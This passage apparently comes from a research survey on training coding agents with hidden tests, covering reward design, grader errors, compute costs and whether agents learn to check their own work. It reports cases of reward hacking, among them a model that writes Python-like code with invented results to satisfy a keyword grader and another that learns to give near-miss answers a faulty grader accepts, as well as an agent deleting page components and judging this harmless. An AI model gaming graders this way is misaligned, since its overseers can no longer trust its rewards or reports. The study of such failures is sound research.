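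Now take eight rollouts of the calendar task, which has 12 fail-to-pass and 100 pass-to-pass tests. Seven pass all the pass-to-pass tests and 11, 11, 10, 9, 9, 6 and 6 of the fail-to-pass tests. The eighth passes all 12 fail-to-pass tests but fails one pass-to-pass test. The table gives the advantages under each reward, with an extra column where the reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests passed.

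| Rollout | All-or-nothing | Fraction of all 112 | Fraction of the 12 new tests | Gated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12 (two rollouts) | 0 | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.94 |
| 10 of 12 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.36 | +0.65 |
| 9 of 12 (two rollouts) | 0 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.36 |
| 6 of 12 (two rollouts) | 0 | −1.59 | −1.54 | −0.51 |
| 12 of 12, one existing test broken | 0 | +0.95 | +1.31 | −2.24 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the fraction of all 112 tests passed, the rollout that broke the library ties with the best two of the others, because each failed one test. If only the new tests count, that rollout scores highest of the eight.

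The gate reduces this rollout's reward to zero, the lowest in the group. Mehta and colleagues wanted to ensure that an agent could never gain by trading new behaviour against existing behaviour. But the advantage of −2.24 applies to the whole rollout, so it also discourages whatever check led the agent to handle nested ranges correctly. The zero also lowers the group's average reward to 0.65, so the two rollouts that failed three of the 12 new tests now count as better than average.

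Using the fraction of all tests passed as the reward has another weakness. An agent that submitted the starting code unchanged would pass the 100 existing tests and earn 100/112, or 0.89. Any edit risks some of that reward for a possible gain of 0.11.

### Groups without a signal

An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal whenever all the rollouts in a group fail or all of them pass. If each of G rollouts passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

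q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% at q = 0.5, 43% at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05. Larger groups lower it but use more compute. Ye and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward with 32 rollouts per task, which by the same formula lowers the probability to 3% at q = 0.1 and 19% at q = 0.05.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with a training set's average pass rate gives far too low a figure for the share of groups that carry no signal. Suppose the agent can't solve half the tasks and passes each of the others 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 25%, for which the formula gives 10%, but just over half the groups carry no signal. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a similar gap in nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The average reward was about 0.26, for which the formula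 gives 9%, but 65% of the groups carried no signal.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that an all-or-nothing reward is most informative when about half the rollouts pass. One of their measures is the number of ways to pair a success with a failure. With eight rollouts, there are 16 such pairs when four pass and 7 when one passes. On hard tasks, they give new rollouts a head start by replaying the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. This could make it harder for the agent to learn to check its work, because if every rollout in a group starts after a useful check, comparing them can't reward the agent for making that check.

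Partial credit avoids many of these empty groups. It ranks the seven calendar rollouts that kept existing behaviour, even though none of them is correct. Mehta and colleagues had good reason to expect such near misses. Before training, their model's median failed run on the DeepSWE benchmark still passed 86% of the tests of new behaviour, and 84% of its failed runs broke nothing.

### What partial credit rewards

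Under the gated fraction, the two calendar rollouts with 11 passes have an advantage of +0.94, although both might return 9:00–11:00 for a meeting that lasts until 17:00. Training then reinforces submitting without testing a nested range.

Partial credit also weakens the reward for finding the last fault. Suppose the eighth rollout had passed all 12 new tests without breaking anything. Under the all-or-nothing reward, its advantage would be +2.65 and the rollouts with 11 passes would get −0.38, a difference of about 3. Under the gated fraction, they would get +1.31 and +0.83, a difference of less than 0.5. An all-or-nothing reward therefore gives an agent a much stronger incentive to look for the case it has missed, provided that at least one rollout finds it.

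Partial credit has tended to speed up early learning without improving the final result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on short programming problems, changing only the reward. In their main comparison, the model solved 40.9% of the test problems on a single attempt after training on the fraction of tests passed, and 40.6% after training on the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the all-or-nothing model solved more, 57.6% compared with 55.6%. Starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing a third of the way through training made little difference.

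Li and colleagues then examined 392 problems where no rollout in the group was fully correct. A language model sorted the failed programs into those that a small repair would fix and those that took a wrong approach. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 (36.5%) had a wrong-approach program that passed more tests than any repairable one. One such program used brute force and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, training on the fraction of tests passed would have reinforced at least one wrong approach while discouraging at least one repairable program.

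Easy tests are part of the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, examined a collection of contest problems before training and found that for 53% of them, over 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs usually passed them. A program can then beat the group's average just by passing a few more easy tests.

This problem is worse in repositories because most of their tests cover old behaviour. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a repository agent. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, the model's performance collapsed within 50 training steps. They attribute this partly to the tests of old behaviour (pass-to-pass tests), since the penalty for breaking them can outweigh the reward for new behaviour and discourage the agent from changing anything. A reward that balanced the two kinds of test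 avoided the collapse, but the model then scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than the 34.6% it reached with an all-or-nothing reward. It had scored 26.0% before training.

Their own method did improve on the all-or-nothing reward. It groups tests that fail on exactly the same patches, so a hundred tests of one function count as one. It then weights each group by how many distinct kinds of patch fail it. In the calendar example, the 99 existing tests that every rollout passes would get no weight, and the one that the eighth rollout broke would count about as much as a new test that only one kind of patch failed. The trained agent solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified and 20.2% of the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved 16.5% of those Python tasks.

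None of these studies compared the gated fraction with an all-or-nothing reward. Mehta and colleagues used the gated fraction in their only training run, so their gains don't show whether it works better. It avoids the flaw behind the collapse, because an agent earns nothing for leaving the code unchanged. But the agent can still earn most of the reward for incomplete work, and the results on short problems are a reason for caution about that.

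### Random grader errors

These calculations assume that the grader is right, which unfair and incomplete tests often prevent. Let φ be the false-negative rate (the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution), ψ the false-positive rate (the chance that it accepts an incorrect one), and p the chance that a solution is correct. With an all-or-nothing reward, correct solutions contribute p(1 − φ) to the average reward and incorrect ones contribute (1 − p)ψ. Adding these gives

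expected reward = ψ + (1 − φ − ψ)p

Suppose φ is 0.2, ψ is 0.1, and careful checking raises p from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected reward rises from 0.45 to 0.52, so a real gain of 0.10 appears as 0.07, which is harder to detect. With a perfect grader, an experimenter would need about 385 rollouts with the checks and 385 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With these grading errors, the experimenter would need about 800 of each. Training has much the same difficulty because rollouts also vary for many reasons other than checking.

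Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of group-relative training around the factor 1 − φ − ψ. When it is positive, the model learns more slowly than with a perfect grader but should eventually reach the same accuracy. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. They saw the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors. Because real training runs are limited in length, slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, compare two of Rad and colleagues' runs, both with a factor of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a perfect grader.

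How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted some of the test results at random. When they inverted every result in a group, performance stayed within about one percentage point of the error-free runs at error rates up to 20%, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so with 10% of groups inverted, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Inverting the results of individual rollouts reduced performance more. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors.

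Individual grading errors can reward incorrect work. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, so an all-or-nothing reward should give no signal. If the grader accepts each wrong rollout with probability ψ = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Random errors like this favour different rollouts each time and tend to cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to the training.

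Flaky tests are the most common source of nearly random error, and a gated reward is especially sensitive to them. If each of 100 pass-to-pass tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 9.5% of the rollouts that broke nothing will get a reward of 0. Rerunning any failed pass-to-pass test before applying the gate would remove nearly all of these errors if the failures are independent.

### Errors that repeat

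A defective test is wrong in the same way every time, so more rollouts of the task don't average out the error. Its effect depends on how many rollouts fail it. If no rollout uses the exact error message that the unfair calendar test requires, every rollout fails under an all-or-nothing reward, and the group provides no training signal. Under the gated fraction, the test lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. A defective pass-to-pass test that always fails would reduce every gated reward to zero.

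The problem is worse if one rollout guesses the wording. If all eight solutions are otherwise correct, the one that guessed gets +2.65 under the all-or-nothing reward and the other seven get −0.38. Training then reinforces the guess along with everything else in that rollout, and discourages the seven other attempts, including any careful checks they contain.

A missing test also makes the grader repeat the same error. If the calendar suite had no test for nested ranges, the grader would always accept code that mishandled them, and a rollout that checked for this fault would earn no more reward than one that didn't. The suite's average false-positive rate could still be low.

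*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and repeated grading errors on arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors slowed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in one particular format also slowed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. Repeated false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted wrong answers that were close, the model learned to give close answers, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer earned the reward. Rollouts then differed little in reward, so accuracy stopped improving.

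In another run, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. The false-positive rate at the start of training didn't predict which grading errors would cause a collapse.

Those errors were artificial and easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the natural gaps in a real set of tests. Models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps on short Python problems, with either about three original tests per problem or about a hundred generated ones. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and an audit found that about 48% of the disputed rewards had gone to wrong code. Yet on new problems, the model trained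 on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained on the generated tests. The model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps, because the share of false positives didn't grow during training and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

Ye, Liu and colleagues found a larger effect from better tests with *Themis*, a system that generates tests for contest problems. About 4,000 problems in their training collection had five tests or fewer. Training 7-billion-parameter models with the generated tests improved benchmark results by 3–5%. Their models were larger and their problems harder than Zhang's, and either difference could explain the larger effect.

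Almost all of this evidence comes from models that write a single answer. Gupta and Joshi found no study, up to September 2026, that trained agents and measured the effect of grader errors. Of the 46 training studies they reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. The closest evidence for agents is from the Qwen Team and from Ye and colleagues, who compared filtered with unfiltered tasks but changed several things at once. Zhang's reassuring result may not carry over to agents, because an agent can try many more ways of earning a reward than a model that writes one short program.

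### Crediting self-written checks

*Ockhamareto* (2026) points out that even an accurate reward credits useful and pointless steps alike, because standard group-relative training gives all the model's text in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose one of the two successful calendar rollouts tried a nested range, fixed the fault this exposed, and then ran a test that could not fail. Both tests would get +1.73. If another rollout made the same nested-range check but failed for a different reason, all its text would get −0.58, including the check.

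Repetition across rollouts and tasks corrects some of this. Suppose four of the eight rollouts contain the useless test, including one of the two successes and three of the six failures. The total credit for running it is then 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. But if the test appears in four rollouts at random, those four will include both successes in about one group of eight in five, and training will reinforce the test. Over many tasks these chance associations should cancel out. If the useless test tends to accompany careful work, however, training will keep reinforcing it.

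Xu and colleagues make the credit more precise by using the agent's own tests as checkpoints. Whenever the agent tests its work, the training system saves a copy of the project and later scores that copy with the hidden tests. If the code passed 11 new tests at that point and a later edit reduced this to 9, the earlier steps get credit for the better version. The agent never sees these scores. Adding the checkpoints to the balanced partial-credit reward raised results from 34.5% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.9% to 19.4% on the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The method credits the edits made before a check regardless of how thorough the check was.

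Other methods try to score every step. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a method that repeats each code change in a separate copy of the environment and measures progress there. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate whether each step made progress, but demonstrates this on household and shopping tasks. Scoring a check this way is hard because its value often depends on what the agent does with the result.

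*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim et al., 2026) rewards the self-written tests directly. The agent submits a patch and a test, and the training system runs the test on incorrect versions of the code. Some of these versions are made by altering the patch, and others come from failed rollouts of the same task. The hidden tests confirm that they are wrong. A correct patch earns 3 points, and the other parts of the reward, including the score for the test, can never give an incorrect patch a higher total than a correct one.

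When a rollout does well, its assertions also share extra credit for the faults they catch. Suppose a calendar test has three assertions. Only the first catches a version that mishandles nested ranges, and the other two both catch a version that changes the input list. If the two faults have equal weight, the first assertion gets half the extra credit and the others get a quarter each. Because assertions that catch the same fault split its credit, repeating an assertion doesn't increase the total.

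On a fixed set of patches, tests written by the agent trained this way rejected 87.4% of the incorrect patches, up from 73.0% before this stage of training. Rewarding only correct patches produced about a third of the overall improvement in telling correct patches from incorrect ones. So a reward based on the hidden tests alone can improve an agent's own tests, but it improved them much less than a reward aimed at those tests did. The agent also had some help that purely hidden grading would not provide, because it could see incorrect versions that its test had failed to catch and revise its work.

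Rewarding tests only for catching faults could make them too strict. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that some agents never submitted their work because their own tests were too demanding, while others kept repeating checks because they lacked confidence. Its training system forces a submission and adjusts the reward according to why the rollout ended. Mohsin and colleagues subtract 0.25 points when the agent's test rejects a correct patch and 0.5 when it accepts an incorrect one.

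## What hidden tests cost in training compute

Hiding the grading tests can increase the compute needed for training in four ways. The model may learn nothing from a larger share of rollout groups. Each rollout may take longer because the agent has to build its own checks. The tasks need more validation to make sure they are fair, and the grader has to run in a clean copy of the project.

### Grading, environments and task building

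Running the grader takes little compute. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 training rollouts of a coding agent under three kinds of grader. The agent's own work took 2,308 seconds on average, and grading added between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest grader, an AI agent that explored the project instead of running tests, took 7.2% of the total time. The checkpoint method of Xu and colleagues grades an average of 2.35 extra versions of the code per rollout, but this grading runs on CPUs and leaves the GPUs free for the model.

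Each rollout also needs its own environment, which the training system must set up and later reset. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many other kinds of reinforcement learning avoid this overhead. But an agent with visible tests needs an environment too, so hiding the tests adds at most a second container for grading.

Each task only has to be built once, but building it also uses rollouts. Ye and colleagues used at least six rollouts to screen each task they kept before training. That adds little compute for a team that trains with 32 rollouts per task, as they did. With 8 rollouts per task, screening could take as much compute as the first training visit, and tasks that fail the screening use compute too.

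### Rollouts per informative group

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group is informative only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each of G rollouts passes with probability q, the average number of rollouts needed to get one informative group is the group size divided by the chance that the group is informative. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the formula:

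rollouts per informative group = G / (1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G)

At q = 0.1, a group of 8 rollouts is informative 57% of the time, so getting one informative group takes an average of 8 / 0.57, or about 14 rollouts. A group of 32 is informative 97% of the time, so getting one takes about 33 rollouts.

| Chance that a rollout passes | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 32 |
| 10% | 14 | 33 |
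| 5% | 24 | 40 |
| 1% | 104 | 116 |

For very hard tasks, the two columns converge because the system needs about 1/q rollouts to get one success, however it groups them. At 38 minutes per rollout, 14 rollouts take about 9 hours of agent time and 33 take about 21 hours, although many run in parallel.

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent passes 90% of the time takes as many rollouts as one it passes 10% of the time. Hiding the tests can therefore raise or lower the number of rollouts needed. With groups of 8, if the agent passes a task 50% of the time with visible tests and 10% without, hiding them raises the number from 8 to 14. If it passes 98% of the time with visible tests and 94% without, hiding them lowers the number from 54 to 20. The 98% and 94% rates are close to what Cuadron and Gupta measured in finished models with and without the tests for earlier requests.

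Real training sets mix easy and hard tasks, which makes larger groups look less efficient. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The share of groups with identical rewards was 62% with 4 rollouts per problem, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32, or about 11, 15, 25 and 46 rollouts for each informative group, meaning one whose rewards differed. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts at 34% of the problems and solved 17% every time, and larger groups did little for either set of problems.

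The pattern seems similar for coding agents. In Xu and colleagues' training on repositories, 47.9% of groups of 8 rollouts were informative under an all-or-nothing reward, which works out to about 17 rollouts per informative group. Weighted partial credit raised the share to 75.1%, or about 11 rollouts per informative group. The difference was larger in *InfiniteWeb* (2026), where an agent that operates websites made four attempts at each of 4,000 tasks. An all-or-nothing reward gave a signal on 174 tasks, while partial credit gave one on 767.

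### Why a designer may still choose larger groups

Validated tasks are scarce, and a larger group is less likely to waste one. The larger group helps most when training uses each task only once or twice.

A larger group also gives a better estimate of the average that each rollout is compared with, and it contains more pairs of a success and a failure. At q = 0.1, 32 rollouts of one task contain about 89 such pairs on average, whereas four groups of 8 contain about 20 in total. Some pairs share a rollout, so 89 pairs don't provide over four times as much information as 20. The formula for rollouts per informative group ignores both benefits.

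Koyluoglu's results show a modest advantage for using more rollouts per problem when the training system picks problems at random. With 128 rollouts per step, the model scored 40.9% when each step used 32 problems with 4 rollouts each, and 41.6% when each step used 4 problems with 32 rollouts each. Using 4 problems with 16 rollouts each did just as well with half the compute.

### Whether rollouts get longer

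The two main studies of training with hidden tests disagree about whether an agent takes longer when it writes its own checks, although one would expect it to. Ye and colleagues found that the average number of tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per rollout rose on their own validation tasks, while the pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. They also counted the agent's turns on outside benchmarks at the start and end of training. Mehta and colleagues counted steps before and after training.

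| Benchmark | Study | Measure | Before or early | After or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Ye and colleagues | Mean turns | 37.3 | 50.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Ye and colleagues | Mean turns | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| ProgramBench | Ye and colleagues | Mean turns | 155.1 | 122.8 |
| DeepSWE | Mehta and colleagues | Median steps | 150 | 98 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Mehta and colleagues | Median steps | 102 | 78 |

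The longest rollouts got shorter and the shorter ones got longer. This may be because an untrained agent wastes many steps on a big job and gives up too early on a small one, but neither study tested that. On SWE-Bench Pro, the extra turns seem to come mainly from exploration. The agent made about 12 more read and search requests before its first edit, while the number of different checks it ran after its last edit barely changed.

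Steps are also a poor measure of compute. Mehta and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens in a single turn, so an agent could take fewer steps and still generate more text. They did not report token counts.

Neither study trained a second model with visible tests, so neither measures how much extra training compute hidden tests require. An agent with visible tests also uses steps to run them and repair failures, and its rollouts could be longer than those of an agent that makes one good check of its own. No published study appears to have trained the same agent on the same tasks with hidden and with visible tests and compared how fast it learned. Gehring and colleagues came closest by training a model with and without feedback from public tests, but their model could not run its own programs, and they evaluated each version under the conditions it had trained in.

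### Keeping only tasks with mixed outcomes

Ye and colleagues kept only tasks that a frontier model solves some of the time. This immediately removes much of the wasted compute, but the model in training may find different tasks hard. The selection also goes out of date as that model improves. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from identical rewards to mixed ones during training.

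Koyluoglu compared several ways of choosing training problems, using 8 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. The untrained model scored 37.5% on held-out problems, and training on randomly chosen problems raised this to 40.2%. Dropping every problem that the untrained model had solved in none or all of eight attempts cut the share of groups whose rollouts all received the same reward from 46% to 18%, and the score rose to 41.2%.

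But finding those problems meant answering all 37,970 candidate problems eight times each. That is about 304,000 answers, over nine times as many as the largest of the main training runs generated. Later runs with the same model can reuse the results. For a coding agent that takes half an hour per attempt, screening on this scale would make sense only if many runs used the results.

Another method, DAPO, drops silent groups as they occur and generates new ones until the batch is full. It reached 42.5% in the same comparison but needed 137 rollouts per step instead of 64. *Selective Rollout* (2026) criticizes DAPO for discarding these groups only after generating them in full, and proposes stopping rollouts midway if they seem likely to earn the same reward. That looks risky with hidden tests, because agents do much of their checking late. Two calendar rollouts could be identical at the halfway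 point and differ only in whether the agent later tries a nested range.

Removing silent groups doesn't guarantee faster learning. Across ten ways of dividing the rollouts in a step, Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of silent groups an adaptive method removed and the accuracy it gained.

A strict filter could also discard the tasks from which agents would learn the most about checking their work. If every screening attempt at the calendar task overlooks nested ranges, the filter rejects the task, even though an agent that later learned to try such cases would benefit from training on it. If someone has confirmed that the tests are fair, setting these tasks aside to retry later would be better than deleting them.

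### Removing defective tasks

Many of the tasks that a model never solves are defective, as *The Verification Horizon* found, and no group size helps with those.

The comparison of filtered and unfiltered tasks by Ye and colleagues is the best evidence that filtering saves compute, because they evaluated every run over the same range of training steps:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Their validation tasks |
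|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Even a model trained on 1,000 filtered tasks did slightly better than one trained on 8,000 unfiltered tasks. On the validation tasks, it reached that level by step 30 of the 70 shown. The validation tasks came from the same filtered collection, which favours the filtered sets, but DeepSWE did not come from that collection.

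The saving is smaller than it appears in the table because the comparison leaves out the compute spent on cleaning and screening. Filtering gained only 0.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which might not have justified that extra compute.

### Ordering tasks by difficulty

Starting with easier tasks gives the agent some successes to learn from before it attempts harder ones. Mehta and colleagues put their 1,000 repository tasks first and their 700 command-line tasks second, because the untrained model passed slightly more of the repository tasks. They didn't test another order, so their results don't show whether this order helped.

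Koyluoglu's adaptive method chooses the difficulty of problems during training. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them. For each bin, it estimates how much the rewards vary and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. At each choice, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate, takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw, and uses the results to update that bin's estimate. The estimates for unused bins become more uncertain over time, so the method eventually tries those bins again.

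With 64 rollouts per step, the adaptive method reached 42.3%, nearly matching DAPO with less than half the rollouts. On short programs graded all-or-nothing, it matched random selection's best score with 63% of the rollouts. It was less useful for reaching modest scores, since it needed 8,000 rollouts to reach 40% on the mathematics problems, while random selection needed 4,000. Its gains came from solving familiar problems more consistently, and the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts did not increase.

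The models were small and mostly answered mathematics questions, and the sorting depended on the compute-heavy screening pass. Still, the approach suits training with hidden tests because it favours tasks that the agent fails often enough for a self-written check to help.

### Disclosing some tests early in training

A designer could show some of the tests at first, to produce more successes, and hide them later. In the closest experiment, *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) disclosed test output after a failure throughout training. A 4-billion-parameter agent first attempted each task with the grading tests hidden. If it failed, the system restored the original project and let the agent try again, showing it the failed patch and an excerpt of the test output. Each attempt kept its own reward, and the system compared all the attempts at a task together.

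An agent trained with second attempts and information about its failures solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt, compared with 38.9% for an agent trained without second attempts. A third agent, trained with second attempts but no information about its failures, solved 40.4%, so roughly half of the improvement came from the extra attempts alone. Over the first 70 training steps, however, first-attempt success with failure information averaged 0.7 points lower than in ordinary training, even though training used up to 128 extra rollouts per step on top of the usual 128.

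A calculation with invented numbers suggests that disclosure saves the most compute on tasks the agent almost never solves unaided. Suppose eight agents attempt a task, and each one that fails tries again with the test output. If disclosure raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%, getting an informative group, one with both successes and failures, takes about 26 rollouts instead of 104. If it raises the chance from 10% to 20%, it takes about 16 instead of 14, so the second attempts use more compute than they save. But on the harder tasks, most of the successes come from agents that saw the test output, so training mainly reinforces repairing a reported fault.

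In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents hints instead of raw test output after failed attempts. A stronger model that knew the correct patch wrote the hints, which could include what the tests expected. When tested without hints, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with them solved 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.8% for one trained without them. The reported standard deviation was 3.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train a code-repair agent to imitate, token by token, a teacher that could see hints. A few decisions determine whether a repair succeeds, but such imitation spreads the training signal over thousands of tokens that hardly matter.

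Unlike these studies, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withdrew help gradually. It added worked examples to between half and all of the prompts at the start of training, then reduced that share linearly to zero by the end. A designer could apply the same schedule to tests, but should show them to every rollout in a group or to none. Otherwise the rollouts that saw the tests would usually score higher than the others, and training would reinforce whatever those agents happened to do.

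## Measuring whether agents learn to test their own work

If hiding the tests works as intended, an agent trained that way should find more of its own mistakes on new tasks. A higher benchmark score isn't enough to show this, because training may also have made the agent better at programming, reading instructions or using its tools. Researchers have therefore looked at how agents go about tasks as well as their scores.

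### The Surge AI training run

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active at a time. They used only reinforcement learning, without first training the model to imitate good solutions. Experts wrote all 1,700 tasks for Surge AI. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to make a specific change to a real project, and the task statement listed edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what had to stay the same. In the other 700, the agent had a working environment and had to produce a concrete result, which a hidden program inspected.

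The agent never saw the tests of the requested behaviour. The tests of existing behaviour came from each project's own suite and, in about half the repository tasks, also from hidden tests written by the task's author. Training made roughly one pass through the tasks in 108 steps. Each step used 16 tasks with eight rollouts per task, for a total of 13,824 rollouts.

The team then ran the model on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks. The Terminal-Bench series consists of hard command-line tasks.

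| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

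Three of the intervals include zero, and the largest gain is from one solved task to five out of 20. Terminal-Bench 4 is mostly a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two rows are not independent. Counting that pair once, the pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from public leaderboards. When the team ran the untrained model on DeepSWE, it scored lower, at 26.5%, so the published comparison probably understates the gain. The team did not run the untrained model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the result in that row is less certain than its interval suggests.

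The model's score also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which used harnesses it had never trained with. But the intervals account only for the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts. Mehta and colleagues did only one training run, and a second on the same tasks could have produced a better or worse model.

### Three tasks before and after training

Before training, 59% of the model's 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 80% of the tests of new behaviour. Self-written checks could help with these near misses, because the agent has little left to repair once it finds the fault.

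The share of tests passed is only a rough measure of how much work is missing. In one task, the agent had to extend FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, to meet 20 requirements. Requirement 18 was middleware, code that handles each web request as it passes through, with the methods `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The untrained model built almost everything correctly but wrote these as free-standing functions instead of methods of the middleware. The 16 tests that called the methods failed and the other 121 passed, so missing one requirement out of 20 caused 12% of the tests to fail. The trained model put the methods in the right place and passed all 137 tests.

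A one-line call to `get_stats()`, written as the statement described, would have exposed the mistake. The trained model may have avoided it just by keeping track of the requirements, so this case concerns reading as much as testing.

In the second case, which is more directly about testing, the agent had to make default parameter values work in both anonymous functions, `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, `func f(a = 1)`. The untrained model wrote code that handled only the anonymous form, and every test it wrote used that form. Its tests missed the same case as its code, much as the calendar agent tested two overlapping ranges but never one inside the other. The trained model started with the named example from the task statement, then tested anonymous functions, parameter lists that ran over several lines, functions called as soon as they were defined, and other variants. Mehta and colleagues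 note that both models tested often but chose different cases.

The third task was to stop a website's elements from moving while its pages loaded, without losing any visible elements, styling or analytics. The untrained model eliminated the movement, partly by deleting two components. It reviewed its work before finishing and noticed the deletion, but judged it harmless because some of the components' styling now existed elsewhere. The trained model noted what had to remain before it edited anything, and kept both components.

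In the other published cases, which include the spectral solver and the Zstandard decompressor, the trained model built its own reference data.

### Why these cases prove little about hidden tests

Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model passed. On any such task, the untrained model's attempt contains a mistake that the trained model's attempt avoids, whether or not training changed how the agent tests.

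Some of these pairs will also arise by chance. Suppose both models solve a task 40% of the time. With one attempt each, there is a 24% probability (0.6 × 0.4) that the untrained model fails and the trained one passes, which makes the task look newly solved although the solve rate hasn't changed. The opposite result is equally likely. Chen, Peng and colleagues saw this kind of turnover when GPT-5.2 gained 27 solved tasks and lost 27 others after a change of prompt.

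A fairer comparison would include tasks that the trained model newly failed. It would also have reviewers judge a random sample of attempts without knowing which model made them or whether they passed. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred before and after training, so the cases can't show that any kind of mistake became rarer.

Even if the agent did learn to test better, hidden tests may not be the reason. The training combined them with detailed lists of requirements, partial credit for each test, and a reward of zero for breaking existing behaviour. The FastAPI improvement could come from the lists and the partial credit, and the website improvement from the zero reward. Mehta and colleagues describe hidden graders as common in this kind of training, and say their tasks differ from others in the itemised requirements and the form of the reward. They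 work for the company that built the tasks, which has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks improve a model.

### Counting checks during training

Ye and colleagues measured behaviour over whole sets of rollouts, so their results don't depend on selected cases. Their model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, also trained with hidden tests and improved on other kinds of work. Its score rose from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

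The measure of checking was the number of different verification commands an agent ran after its last edit to the project. These could be project tests, temporary test programs, one-line checks or trial runs of the program. Repeating a command didn't increase the count.

| Tasks | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.61 |
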